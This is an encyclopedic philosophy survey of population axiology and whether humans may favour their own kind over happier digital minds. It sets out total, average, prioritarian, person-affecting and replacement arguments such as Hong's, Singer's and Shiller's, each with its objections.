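# Whether impartial value theory permits partiality toward goods of one's own kind of existence

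## Impartial value, permission and kinds of existence

Under an impartial theory of value, each being's benefits count equally toward how good an outcome is, no matter who is judging. Philosophers have mostly developed such theories with human populations in mind, but some now also consider non-human beings who might live better than humans do, on fewer resources. If such beings are possible, most impartial theories rank a world full of them above a world full of humans. Philosophers disagree about whether, and on what grounds, humans may reject that ranking, or accept it and still favour human life.

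A single case can illustrate most of the terms. A human committee controls an uninhabited moon with enough energy and materials to support either 1,000 happy humans or 10,000 even happier digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware). On a scale where 0 marks the point at which a life becomes worth living, each human would score 50 and each digital mind 80. The committee is deciding whom to bring into existence, so nobody has to die under either plan. Other cases are harsher. The word "replacement" covers all of them, whether humans give way to other beings because someone kills them, because they stop having children, or because their resources go elsewhere.

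### Which moon is better

The scores represent welfare, or well-being, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Ranking whole outcomes from individual scores requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the candidate theories for cases where outcomes differ in how many people ever live and in who they are. These theories rank entire histories, from the remote past to the remote future, rather than the state of the world at one moment.

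On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it. Write n for the number of beings who ever live and w for their average lifetime welfare:

value = n × w

Ten people at 80 make a total of 800. Adding ten more at 20 raises the total to 1,000, so the larger population is better.

On the average view, an outcome is better the greater the welfare per being who ever lives in it:

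value = w

Ten people at 80 have an average of 80. Adding ten more at 20 lowers the average to 50, so the larger population is worse.

The total view also depends on where zero lies, as Greaves points out, and the average view does not. Suppose the scale above is off by 30, so that the lives at 80 are really at 50 and the lives at 20 are really at −10. The ten original people alone now total 500 and all twenty people total 400, so the total view's verdict reverses. The averages are 50 and 20, so the average view's verdict does not change.

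The total and average views agree in the moon case. If we leave out the rest of history, the digital minds have more value both in total (800,000 to 50,000) and on average (80 to 50).

Both views are forms of welfarism, which Bramble's *Welfarism* defines as the view that facts about how individuals are faring fully determine how good a world is. Bramble distinguishes pure welfarists, who count only levels of welfare, from impure welfarists, who can also consider the kind of welfare, who deserves it and how it is distributed. On an impure view, the committee might have something to consider besides the scores. Bramble also distinguishes wide welfarists, who allow one world to be better than another even if different individuals live in each, from narrow welfarists, who do not. Since no inhabitant of the human moon would exist on the digital one, narrow welfarists would deny that either moon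 is better.

Greaves grants that desert or shared culture might matter apart from welfare, and says that writers on population axiology assume such things can be held equal across outcomes. That assumption seems harmless when comparing two human populations, but it is hard to see how the committee could make it, because much of the difference between the two plans is between the culture of 1,000 humans and whatever 10,000 newly made minds would have in its place.

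A digital mind's life on the moon would be good for that mind, but this leaves open whether it would also be good simpliciter, or good full stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) sets out several accounts of how the two are related. On one, what is good simpliciter is the sum of what is good for everyone. On another, it is what is good from the point of view of the universe. Philippa Foot suspected that talk of what is good simpliciter is shorthand for what is good for someone the speaker has left unmentioned, and Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. If the committee chooses humans, no digital mind will exist to have lost anything. So unless never existing can be worse for someone, the claim that the digital moon is better has to be about goodness simpliciter, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks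 that notion is empty.

### What the committee may do

Suppose the committee is not so sceptical and agrees that the digital moon is better. Must it build the digital moon? That takes a further premise:

1. The digital moon is the better outcome.
2. Every agent ought always to do whatever would make things go best.
3. So the committee ought to build the digital moon.

Premise 2 is classical consequentialism. Bramble notes that consequentialism combined with welfarism is utilitarianism. Many philosophers accept something like premise 1 but reject premise 2. Greaves thinks any plausible ethical theory includes an axiology, but an axiology is only part of the theory. A theory may also include constraints, which forbid certain ways of bringing about good results. Or it may include what Samuel Scheffler calls a prerogative, a permission to give one's own concerns more weight than they have impartially.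 Even some consequentialists require only that an outcome be good enough.

A father pays for his daughter's cello lessons, knowing that the same money would do more good if spent on malaria nets. He can accept that the nets would produce the better outcome and still think he is allowed to choose the lessons. Whether he is right is debatable, but his position is consistent. A human committee making a decision about the moon could likewise judge impartially which outcome is better and still hold that it may choose a worse one that favors humans.

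People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the human moon must be better because they feel sure that choosing it would be all right. A prerogative permits a choice without requiring it, so if the committee has only a prerogative, a member who votes for the digital minds does nothing wrong.

Suppose the committee does favour humans. What kind of reason would it be acting on? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has a useful example. I have a reason to phone a friend because it would make her happy. If the reason is that the call would make someone happy, then a stranger who would enjoy the call as much gives me just as strong a reason. That reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that she is *my* friend, the reason is agent-relative: one cannot state it fully without referring back to the person who has it. Thomas Nagel drew the line formally, by asking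 whether the general principle behind a reason contains a variable for the agent. Here are two such principles for the moon, where p is any agent and A any action:

If A will keep humans in existence, then p has reason to do A.

If A will keep p's own kind in existence, then p has reason to do A.

The agent-neutral and agent-relative principles sound alike when humans state them to each other, but they have different implications for a digital mind on the committee. It would have the same reason as everyone else to vote for the human moon under the agent-neutral principle, which is about humans, but a reason to vote against it under the agent-relative principle, which is about p's own kind. The agent-neutral claim is harder to defend because its defenders must show that human existence has value for any agent. Defenders of the agent-relative claim need to show much less, but they must accept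 that digital minds have the same reason to favor their own kind.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, mention an agent-relative view, Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have at least a "human-relative" reason to oppose creating posthumans who would then have the stronger claim on everything. Some philosophers treat value itself as relative, so that one outcome can be better relative to humans and another better relative to digital minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether this kind of value exists is highly controversial.

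### Three things to be partial to

Partiality toward "our own kind" is also ambiguous. One may care about particular beings because they belong to one's own group, which can be called membership partiality. One may care about kind-relative goods, meaning experiences, activities or ways of living that have value only for beings of a certain kind. Growing old alongside someone might be such a good, if it has value only for creatures who age. Or one may care that the kind continues, so that there are humans in ten thousand years, whoever they turn out to be. The literature blurs these three concerns, perhaps because they have occurred together in ordinary human history.

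Most of the goods of human life could survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. If everyone on Earth had their brain scanned and carried on as a computer emulation while their bodies died, the species would be extinct, but the emulated people would keep their languages, marriages and orchestras. They would lose some goods that need a body. Whether any members of our kind would be left depends on whether the kind is a sort of organism or a sort of mind, which nobody has had to decide before.

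Or suppose that biological humans last another million years but give up family, music and conversation, each lying alone in a warm room with an electrode supplying contentment. The species would have survived and its members would be comfortable, but someone who cared about the goods of human life would find nearly all of them gone.

Bramble describes a generation of humans who unanimously decide to be the last. They want no children and do not want humanity to go on, though any descendants would have been well off. Their own lives can be as full of human goods as one likes, and they all get what they want. Bramble offers the case as a problem for welfarism, because the decision seems very bad but is bad for no one. The case is just as awkward for the view that loyalty to fellow humans is by itself a reason to keep the species going. Loyalty to existing humans can even conflict with continuing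 the species, as when a ruler lets the living starve to protect a vault of embryos.

So an argument for one of these does not carry over to the others. Loyalty to existing humans gives little guidance about the moon, because the 1,000 humans do not exist yet and no one alive stands to gain or lose. The committee would have to appeal to the goods of human life or to the continuation of humanity, and continuation gives it only weak support if humanity is secure on Earth.

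Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever physical material they run on. This rules out treating an emulated person as a lesser being, but it does not by itself rule out partiality. I may take my child to the cinema without taking my neighbour's, even though both children have the same moral status. Emulations do make partiality harder to excuse, however. A committee that favours humans over a very alien mind can point to differences in what the two need, but Shulman and Bostrom observe that it cannot use this defence when the minds are so much like our own.

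### Why digital minds might do better

The moon case takes it for granted that digital minds would get more welfare out of the same stock. Shulman and Bostrom give the fullest set of reasons to expect this. They define a super-beneficiary as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea descends from Robert Nozick's "utility monster" of 1974, which he meant as an embarrassment to utilitarians. (A super-patient, in their vocabulary, is something else: a being with higher moral status than a human, whose interests would count for more even when they were no stronger.)

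Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes to super-beneficiaries. The most obvious is that digital minds would be easy to copy. Software can be copied exactly and as fast as hardware becomes available, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Digital minds may also need less energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life.

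Speed is another route. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people do. Such a mind could enjoy a thousand years of life in one calendar year. Faster minds need more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to their speed. Running one mind ten times faster therefore takes about as much hardware as running ten minds and produces about as many years of experience, but all those years can go to a mind that already exists.

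Their argument about the range of welfare is more speculative. Pleasure and pain evolved to reflect what was at stake for reproduction. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances by nearly as much. So humans may have evolved pains more intense than any of their pleasures. An engineer designing a mind would not face this evolutionary pressure and could make its pleasures as intense as the worst human pains, or more so.

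Other routes depend on what well-being is. If it consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose strongest desire is already satisfied, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would not count the satisfaction of such an unreasonable desire as well-being. If well-being includes achievement or friendship, digital minds might have more of both. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that human brains are the ideal size for turning resources into welfare. They rest their case on the number of routes, since only one has to work.

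*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a fair objection to the list. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual, but easy copying only produces many individuals, none of whom need be better than a human at turning resources into welfare. Copies with lives no better than ours add value on the total view, but they don't raise the average above the human level. The digital moon is better on the average view only if each digital life goes better than a human one, which would require greater speed, a wider range of pleasures or something similar.

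Experts seem to find very large numbers of digital minds more plausible than individual minds with far more capacity for welfare than humans. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025) surveyed 67 people from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and neighbouring fields. The median respondent expected that within five years of the first digital mind, such minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. The median respondent also expected minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity to account for 7.5% of digital welfare after ten years, though the most common answer was zero. Some respondents doubted that welfare grows in step with computing power, and others that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. This is weaker evidence against Shulman and Bostrom than it may look, because they are concerned with mature technology and with welfare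 per unit of resources, and a mind can be very efficient without having an enormous capacity for welfare. A fifth of respondents expected digital welfare to be negative on balance, whereas the digital lives on the moon are happy.

The largest assumption is that digital minds have welfare that matters morally. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably built AI could be conscious. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. There is open disagreement about present systems. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic called itself "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models, as Singh (2026) reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AIs do not feel or suffer.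 Sandle (2026) reports in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* that Nagel has also dismissed the idea of conscious chatbots. In the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Suleyman argues that building a conscious machine would be reckless and that nobody should do it, which is close to choosing the human moon. He does not claim that such a machine is impossible.

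## What total, average and related theories say about replacing humans

Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) while discussing how people may treat animals. A utility monster gets "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Because utilitarians must maximise total welfare, they seem required to sacrifice everyone to the monster, which Nozick found unacceptable. He also noticed that people might be in the monster's position relative to animals. If people always gain more from an animal's death than the animal loses, maximising welfare lets them sacrifice animals almost without limit.

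In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster. If billions of people lived on starvation rations while the monster took everything else, its life would have to be millions of times as good as the best human life for this to maximise welfare. Parfit thought that if we could imagine such a life, the monster might seem like a god to us, and we might begin to doubt our right to equality with it. Super-beneficiaries are easier to imagine. They could exceed humans a hundredfold in welfare and tenfold in number without any single life being a million times better than ours.

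### One human at a time

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, uses these more modest figures. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that human's welfare. He then states a principle, Beneficent Replacement: if a population contains a happy human, an otherwise identical population with ten such super-beneficiaries in that human's place is better. From there it takes only a few steps to get rid of everybody:

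1. Imagine a future in which all resources support 100 humans.
2. Put ten super-beneficiaries in the place of one human. By Beneficent Replacement, the new population is better.
3. Do the same with each remaining human in turn. Each population is better than the one before it.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
5. So the population with no humans is better than the one with only humans, and better than every mixture along the way.

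Hong accepts step 4, so he thinks that anyone who considers some mixture of humans and super-beneficiaries better than a world of super-beneficiaries alone must reject Beneficent Replacement.

Neither totalists nor averagists can reject the claim that replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries is an improvement. Suppose each human has a welfare of 1 and each super-beneficiary has 100. The original 100 humans have a total welfare of 100 and an average of 1. The first replacement leaves 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, with a total of 1,099 and an average of about 10.1. After all the replacements, the total is 100,000 and the average is 100. Totalists and averagists hardly need the intermediate steps, since they can compare the first population with the last directly.

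The total and average views disagree about adding many minds that are not very happy. Suppose 10,000 digital minds with welfare 2 are added to 100 humans with welfare 10, without making the humans worse off. The total rises from 1,000 to 21,000, but the average falls from 10 to about 2.1, so on the average view it would be better if the digital minds had never existed. The same reasoning can count against humans. If 100 humans with welfare 10 are added to 1,000 digital minds with welfare 100, the total rises from 100,000 to 101,000, but the average falls from 100 to about 91.8. The average view favours whichever group is better off, and in a world of super-beneficiaries that group would not be humans.

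Humans do slightly better on the total view in this second case, because a totalist has no objection to happy humans who use no resources. But humans do use resources, and a totalist will always ask what else those resources could support.

### Priority, equality and thresholds

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This seems to favor humans, who would be worse off than super-beneficiaries. Formally, prioritarians transform each being's welfare with a function that rises ever more slowly, then add up the results. Hong's example is the square root. With that function, raising a human's welfare from 1 to 4 does more good than raising a super-beneficiary's from 100 to 120, although the super-beneficiary gains over six times as much.

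This no longer helps humans when the choice is about whom to create. A new super-beneficiary with welfare of 100 still contributes 10, so ten of them contribute 100, compared with 1 for the human they replace. Hong also considers a version with a ceiling, where welfare beyond the best human level adds nothing, but ten beings at the ceiling still outweigh one human.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) describes an egalitarian view that starts with total welfare and subtracts a penalty based on the average welfare gap between pairs of individuals. A world of 100 humans with welfare 1 and a world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries with welfare 100 are both perfectly equal, but any mixture of the two groups is unequal. When only one human remains among 990 super-beneficiaries, the egalitarian therefore has an extra reason to replace that human, because doing so would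 make the world perfectly equal.

Critical-level theorists subtract a fixed amount, c, from each being's welfare before adding up, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. In Hong's case, one replacement changes the value by 999 − 9c, which is negative only when c is above 111. That is higher than the super-beneficiaries' welfare, so every life in the example would make the world worse, and Hong observes that a theorist who set c that high ought to advocate extinction. With a lower critical level, the theory can be less favorable to humans than the total view is. In the moon case, if c is 60, settling the moon with 1,000 happy humans at welfare 50 would be worse than leaving it empty.

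Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off, so extra lives matter a lot when the population is small and hardly at all when it is large. A simple version divides total welfare by the number of beings plus 1,000. Each of Hong's replacements raises both population size and average welfare, so variable-value views imply that every one is an improvement.

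The table applies these views to Hong's sequence. The egalitarian row gives the inequality penalty a weight of 0.4 (Tarsney and Thomas allow any weight up to 0.5). The critical level is 0.5.

| View | 100 humans | 1 replaced | 99 replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,099 | 99,001 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 100 | 199 | 9,901 | 10,000 |
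| Egalitarian | 100 | 380 | 98,922 | 100,000 |
| Critical-level | 50 | 1,044.5 | 98,505.5 | 99,500 |
| Variable-value | 0.09 | 0.99 | 49.7 | 50 |

Variable-value theories can also imply that adding humans makes a world worse, even when the humans take nothing from anyone else. Adding 100 humans with welfare 10 each to a world of 100 super-beneficiaries raises its value slightly, from 9.09 to 9.17, but adding them to a world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries lowers its value from 50 to 48.1.

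The rows agree because these theories' rankings depend only on how many beings there are at each level of welfare, not on whether any of them are human. Suppose we line up the members of a population from worst off to best off, before and after a replacement. Welfare at each place in the first line is matched or exceeded at the same place in the second, and the second line continues with more happy beings.

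### Better for whom?

On person-affecting views, it also matters which individuals exist in each outcome. On strong versions, such as narrow welfarism in the moon case, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and worse only if it is worse for someone. Hong also assumes that someone who never exists is neither better off, worse off nor equally well off for it. So if ten digital minds exist in place of Ana, a possible human of the next century, the outcome is no better, and Beneficent Replacement is false.

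This does not favor Ana, though, because the outcome with her in it is no better than the one with the digital minds. The view supports her more if she is already alive and someone proposes to kill her for her resources, because she then exists in both outcomes and is worse off in the one where she is killed.

Hong shows that the strong view cannot make the two outcomes equally good. In the argument, X1 is the all-human population, and X2 is the population after the first replacement, which includes a super-beneficiary named Super Siri. X2+ is the same as X2 except that Super Siri has 100 times as much welfare. X2+ is surely better than X2, since she gains and nobody loses. If X1 and X2 were equally good, X2+ would also have to be better than X1. But on the strong view it cannot be, because nobody is better off in X2+ than in X1, where Super Siri does not exist. The only remaining option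 is that X1 and X2 are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Hong thinks a drawback of the strong view is that it makes any two populations with different members incomparable. That seems slightly overstated, since he grants in a footnote that the view allows for an improvement when someone new is added and everyone already there gains. Even so, the view leaves a great many populations incomparable. Suppose the present generation can raise its own welfare from 100 to 110 by exploiting the environment. The people born later would then have lives at 50, whereas conservation would have led to different people with lives at 100. Exploitation isn't worse for any of those later people, so on the strong view it isn't a worse outcome, though most of us want to say that it is.

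Ralf Bader's version is more permissive in one way, because it lets us compare any two populations of the same size. Hong's populations differ in size, so Bader can call them incomparable. But if each human is replaced by exactly one super-beneficiary, the sizes match, and a view that adds up welfare within populations of equal size presumably favours the super-beneficiaries. It would be odd if humanity's standing depended on the two populations being unequal in size.

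Weak person-affecting views avoid the problem about conservation by treating benefits to particular people as one important dimension of value among several, so an outcome that is better for no one can still be better overall. But this also allows a world of super-beneficiaries to be better overall. A weak person-affecting theorist can object only that each replacement fails to improve things along one dimension, benefits to particular people.

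Of the standard views, only the strong person-affecting ones rule out Beneficent Replacement, and people who hold them can't say that a human future is better than a digital one. They may not even be able to say that it is better than no future at all. In an essay left unfinished at his death in 2017, Parfit imagined human history ending when everyone now alive dies without successors. He described optimists who think that most lives are worth living but see nothing bad in this ending, because they believe that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. He called this the Narrow Telic Principle.

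Person-affecting views might also protect humans only temporarily. Shulman and Bostrom observe that on a strict version, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and even a duty not to if existing people would suffer for it. Once super-beneficiaries exist, however, things can go better or worse for them too, and the view no longer gives us grounds to set their interests aside. Asymmetric versions, on which we have reason to prevent miserable lives but not to create happy ones, can also support creating super-beneficiaries. Some people who hold these views think we must keep the net welfare of the future above zero, which might require a great many happy digital minds to offset the misery of others.

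### Barely happy multitudes

The beings who replace humans in the cases so far are much happier than humans, but the total view does not require this. It implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, which is half the total of two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. Parfit called this enormous population "another Utility Monster", one that is easy to imagine because we only have to picture a drab life and then many such lives.

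He thought that nobody could face such a choice in practice, since a finite stock of resources would not yield the most happiness when spread over so many poor lives. That is plausible for humans, who need food and shelter before their lives are worth living at all, but less obvious for software. If a barely contented mind needs few enough resources to run, a totalist with a fixed supply might do best by running as many as possible. *Eigenism* (2026) warns that utilitarians would have to trade a billion humans with joyful lives for a sprawling and barely happy AI population.

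Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, extends Parfit's argument to insects and then to AI systems. If a large enough population of ants would have more total pleasure than a small population of humans, a utilitarian who had to choose between them should choose the ants. The same goes for solar-powered networks of artificial minds, even if each mind has less capacity for welfare than a human. Sebo would sooner accept this than give up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to it. He does expect humans to keep a role for some time, because humanity must survive for anyone to fill the distant future with happy beings.

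Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion also creates problems. Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal arguments have shown it to be unavoidable unless one rejects some other principle. Critical-level theorists avoid it by setting the critical level c above zero, but their view then implies what Tarsney and Thomas call the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of miserable beings, there is a worse one in which every life is worth living. If c is 5, for instance, 100 miserable beings at −10 score −1,500, while 1,000 beings with mildly good lives at 1 score −4,000.

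Averagists avoid both conclusions, but Parfit thought their view had absurd consequences. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, a child born today is more likely to lower the average for all lives ever lived, so having the child is more likely to be bad. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Averagists could try to fix this by counting only the people who are alive after we act, but that version is worse, because it implies that killing everyone except the most ecstatic would be an improvement.

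Counting both present and future people avoids that result, but Parfit's reply to this version of the average view is directly relevant to replacement. He compares two possible futures. In one, all nations flourish, and the French are the best off. In the other, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can make only enough antidote for France. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would have been, partly because there is no new foreign art or literature. But average well-being is higher, because billions of people whose lives would have been good, but less good than those of the French, never exist. The average view therefore implies that it is better if only France survives.

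Suppose 1,000 super-beneficiaries with a welfare of 100 each live alongside 100 humans with 10 each, for an average of 91.8. Without the humans, the super-beneficiaries would be a little lonelier and have only 95 each. The average would rise to 95, so an averagist must prefer the world without humans, even though it is worse for every super-beneficiary in it. That preference seems hard to defend. A totalist would prefer the world with humans, because total welfare would fall from 101,000 to 95,000 without them.

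### Averages in a crowded universe

Averagists may not escape the totalist's conclusions anyway. Tarsney and Thomas consider what happens when, besides the beings whose existence is at stake, there is a large background population that will exist whatever we do. Suppose the background contains N beings with average welfare c. If we add m more with average welfare w, the overall average changes by

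m(w − c) / (N + m)

When N is much larger than m, the denominator is nearly the same for every option. The options therefore rank by m(w − c), just as they would on a critical-level view with a critical level of c. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and variable-value views both converge with a critical-level view as the background population grows.

A small background population can reverse an averagist's ranking. Consider a choice between 100 humans at welfare 10 and 10,000 digital minds at welfare 2. If nobody else ever exists, the averages are 10 and 2, so an averagist chooses the humans. If 1,000 other beings with an average welfare of 0 also exist, the overall average is about 0.9 with the humans and about 1.8 with the digital minds, so an averagist chooses the digital minds. The ranking flips once there are more than 421 of these other beings.

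The real background population is larger. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the last 500 million years. Fewer than 10^10 humans are alive today. Most wild animals die young, so the average welfare of this background population is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If so, an averagist choosing between modest numbers of humans and digital minds will choose almost exactly as a totalist would, and will sometimes prefer a huge, barely happy population to a smaller, flourishing one, a result Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition.

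Perhaps the background instead consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, in which case its average could be anything, and the results would have little to do with the merits of human life. Suppose again that the moon could hold either 1,000 humans at 50 or 10,000 digital minds at 80. If the background average is 60, the humans count for −10,000 and the digital minds for +200,000. If it is 90, both plans make the world worse, and the humans do less damage (−40,000 against −100,000) only because there are fewer of them. The best plan would then be to leave the moon alone.

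An averagist could object that a mouse should count for less than a person. Tarsney and Thomas reply that weighting mammals by both cortical neurons and lifespan still leaves a background population equivalent to about 10^13 humans, a thousand times the present human population. Averagists could instead ignore everyone outside our causal future, but then two averagists with the same facts can work against each other. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, the first creates a being with welfare −1 only because its existence will later lead the second to create three beings at 5 instead of one at 6. Both would have preferred an outcome with the three beings and a neutral life in place of the bad one.

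A better reason for caution is how large these futures could be. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that a spacefaring civilisation could support 10^52 lives of a century each. All the animals in Earth's past would barely change the average for a population that size. If humans and digital minds could each spread in numbers far beyond 10^20, an averagist would again rank the two futures mainly by how well their inhabitants live, unless there are even larger populations in parts of the universe beyond our reach. Tarsney and Thomas think there may well be, since the universe is at least 100 times larger than the part accessible to us, but they admit that this is speculative.

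### Values besides welfare

Hong's case against the standard theories assumes, for the sake of argument, that only welfare makes one outcome better than another. He thinks replacing humans might destroy other valuable things, and that there may be reasons against it unrelated to how good the outcome is. He sets these aside because he wants welfarists to have grounds for keeping humans too, and he offers them his own theory, which counts the welfare of groups as well as individuals.

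A pluralist, who thinks other things matter besides welfare, can accept every number in this survey and still reject the ranking. On the moon, the digital minds have 750,000 more units of welfare than the humans. A committee member who thinks a human settlement is worth 800,000 units beyond the welfare in it will conclude that the human moon is better. But if an engineer finds a way to run 100,000 minds at 80 units each on the same moon, the gap grows to 7,950,000 units, and the digital moon is better by the same reckoning.

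The pluralist needs something stronger than a fixed bonus to protect humans against every such improvement. They could hold that no amount of welfare could make up for the loss of humanity, which is a strong claim, or that extra happiness adds less and less value, up to some limit. Parfit explored a theory of the second kind, which limits the value of happiness in any period but not the badness of suffering in wretched lives. He found that, on this theory, if even one life in ten billion were wretched, a large enough population would be worse than none, however well everyone else lived. That would count equally against a vast digital civilisation and a vast human one.

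## The argument that humans ought to make way for better-off artificial beings

Ranking a digital world above a human one does not by itself imply that anyone should do anything. According to Erler's commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994) went further and suggested that replacing human beings with AI-based successors could be desirable. The reasoning behind such proposals draws heavily on an older dispute about the ethics of eating meat.

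### Pigs and persons

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without bacon-eaters there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, an extract from his *Practical Ethics*, calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that we may kill an animal if we replace it with another whose life will be as pleasant as the first's would have been, since the new life makes up for the one taken away.

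A utilitarian who holds the total view has to agree, at least in principle. On what Singer calls the prior existence view, only beings who exist already, or will exist whatever we do, count, so the second pig cannot make up for the first. Singer compares sentient beings on the total view to receptacles: it doesn't matter if one breaks, provided the contents go into another without spilling. (He warns against taking this too seriously, since pleasure can't exist outside a conscious being.)

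The argument is hard to limit to pigs. Singer points out that if it is good to create happy life, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can, and mice need much less room than we do. He also imagines parents who order a clone of their child to supply organs. The clone is modified so that its mind never develops beyond infancy. It lives happily until someone kills it painlessly, and it would never have existed without the demand for organs. Anyone who accepts the argument for pigs but rejects it for clones needs a reason other than species for treating them differently.

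Singer wanted to exempt persons, meaning beings aware of themselves as existing over time. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), he once suggested applying the prior existence view to persons and the total view to other sentient beings, but dropped the idea in his second edition. He argued instead that a person usually prefers to go on living, and killing thwarts that preference. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new preferences, created and then satisfied, could not outweigh the thwarted one. Singer replied that creating a preference counts as a negative that satisfying it only cancels, which is why we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

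On this "debit view", even a very happy life has slightly negative value overall, because everybody has some unsatisfied desires. It would therefore have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid that result, Singer adds a second kind of value, which does not depend on preferences and which pleasure, love or knowledge might have. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals* that this undoes the protection for persons. If the good in a child's life can't outweigh the child's unsatisfied desires, having children is wrong. If it can, the good in enough new lives can also outweigh one existing person's desire to live. Singer concedes, in a reply to commentators, that his view does not rule out killing one being to make room for another with a much better life, and a super-beneficiary would have such a life.

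McMahan thinks the best protection is a constraint against killing that holds even when killing would do more good. That seems right for people who are alive. But humans who haven't been conceived have no desire to go on living, and nobody can kill them. Artificial beings could therefore replace the next generation without violating any constraint against killing.

### Valuing people separately

Perhaps the mistake is to picture people as receptacles for value. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie, a consequentialist with two poison victims in front of her and enough anti-venom for one. The total value is the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with critics of utilitarianism that Connie is wrong to treat the two people as fungible, or interchangeable.

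But a utilitarian need not think like Connie. On the view Chappell calls token-monistic, only the sum of welfare has value for its own sake, and each person's welfare is a means to it. On the token-pluralistic view, each person's welfare is a separate good in its own right. A token-pluralist in Connie's position feels torn and has something to regret whomever she saves. In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) quotes Seth Lazar's objection that the monist is a straw man, since aggregate welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together. If Lazar is right, utilitarians had less to fix than Chappell supposed.

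Chappell also suggests that death is bad in a way that never being born is not, because it cuts short plans and projects. This could outweigh the slight gain from replacing someone with a marginally happier substitute, but it is less likely to outweigh the gain from a substitute who is a hundred times happier.

Valuing people separately affects a utilitarian's feelings more than her choices. Suppose, to adapt one of Chappell's examples, that either Bill or Max can have a happy child, and that Bill's child would have the better life. A token-pluralist, who values people separately, can prefer that Bill's child exist and still regret the absence of Max's. Her choice and regret would be the same if Bill's child were artificial and Max's human. Chappell leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating new, happier ones, but that preference wouldn't favor either child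 here, since neither exists yet.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues for replacement without killing anyone. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, consciousness included.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, so these minds can live much better than we do, on fewer resources.
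3. We should make future generations much better off when we can do so at comparatively low cost, even if different beings will exist as a result.
4. Replacing humanity gradually would cost existing people comparatively little.
5. So, once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He mostly takes the first two premises for granted. In support of the second, he says that evolution selected our traits for survival, largely regardless of whether they made our lives enjoyable. As a result, we age, can be cruel and have desires that nobody could fulfil, but a designer of artificial beings need not copy these traits.

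Shiller defends the Future Beneficence Principle by appealing to a more modest principle, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Most people accept this about climate change, even though polluters also change who will be born and so make none of those later people worse off. Shiller thinks polluters act wrongly because they bring about a future with less well-being when they could have brought about one with more. If so, humans who decline to create better-off successors act wrongly for the same reason.

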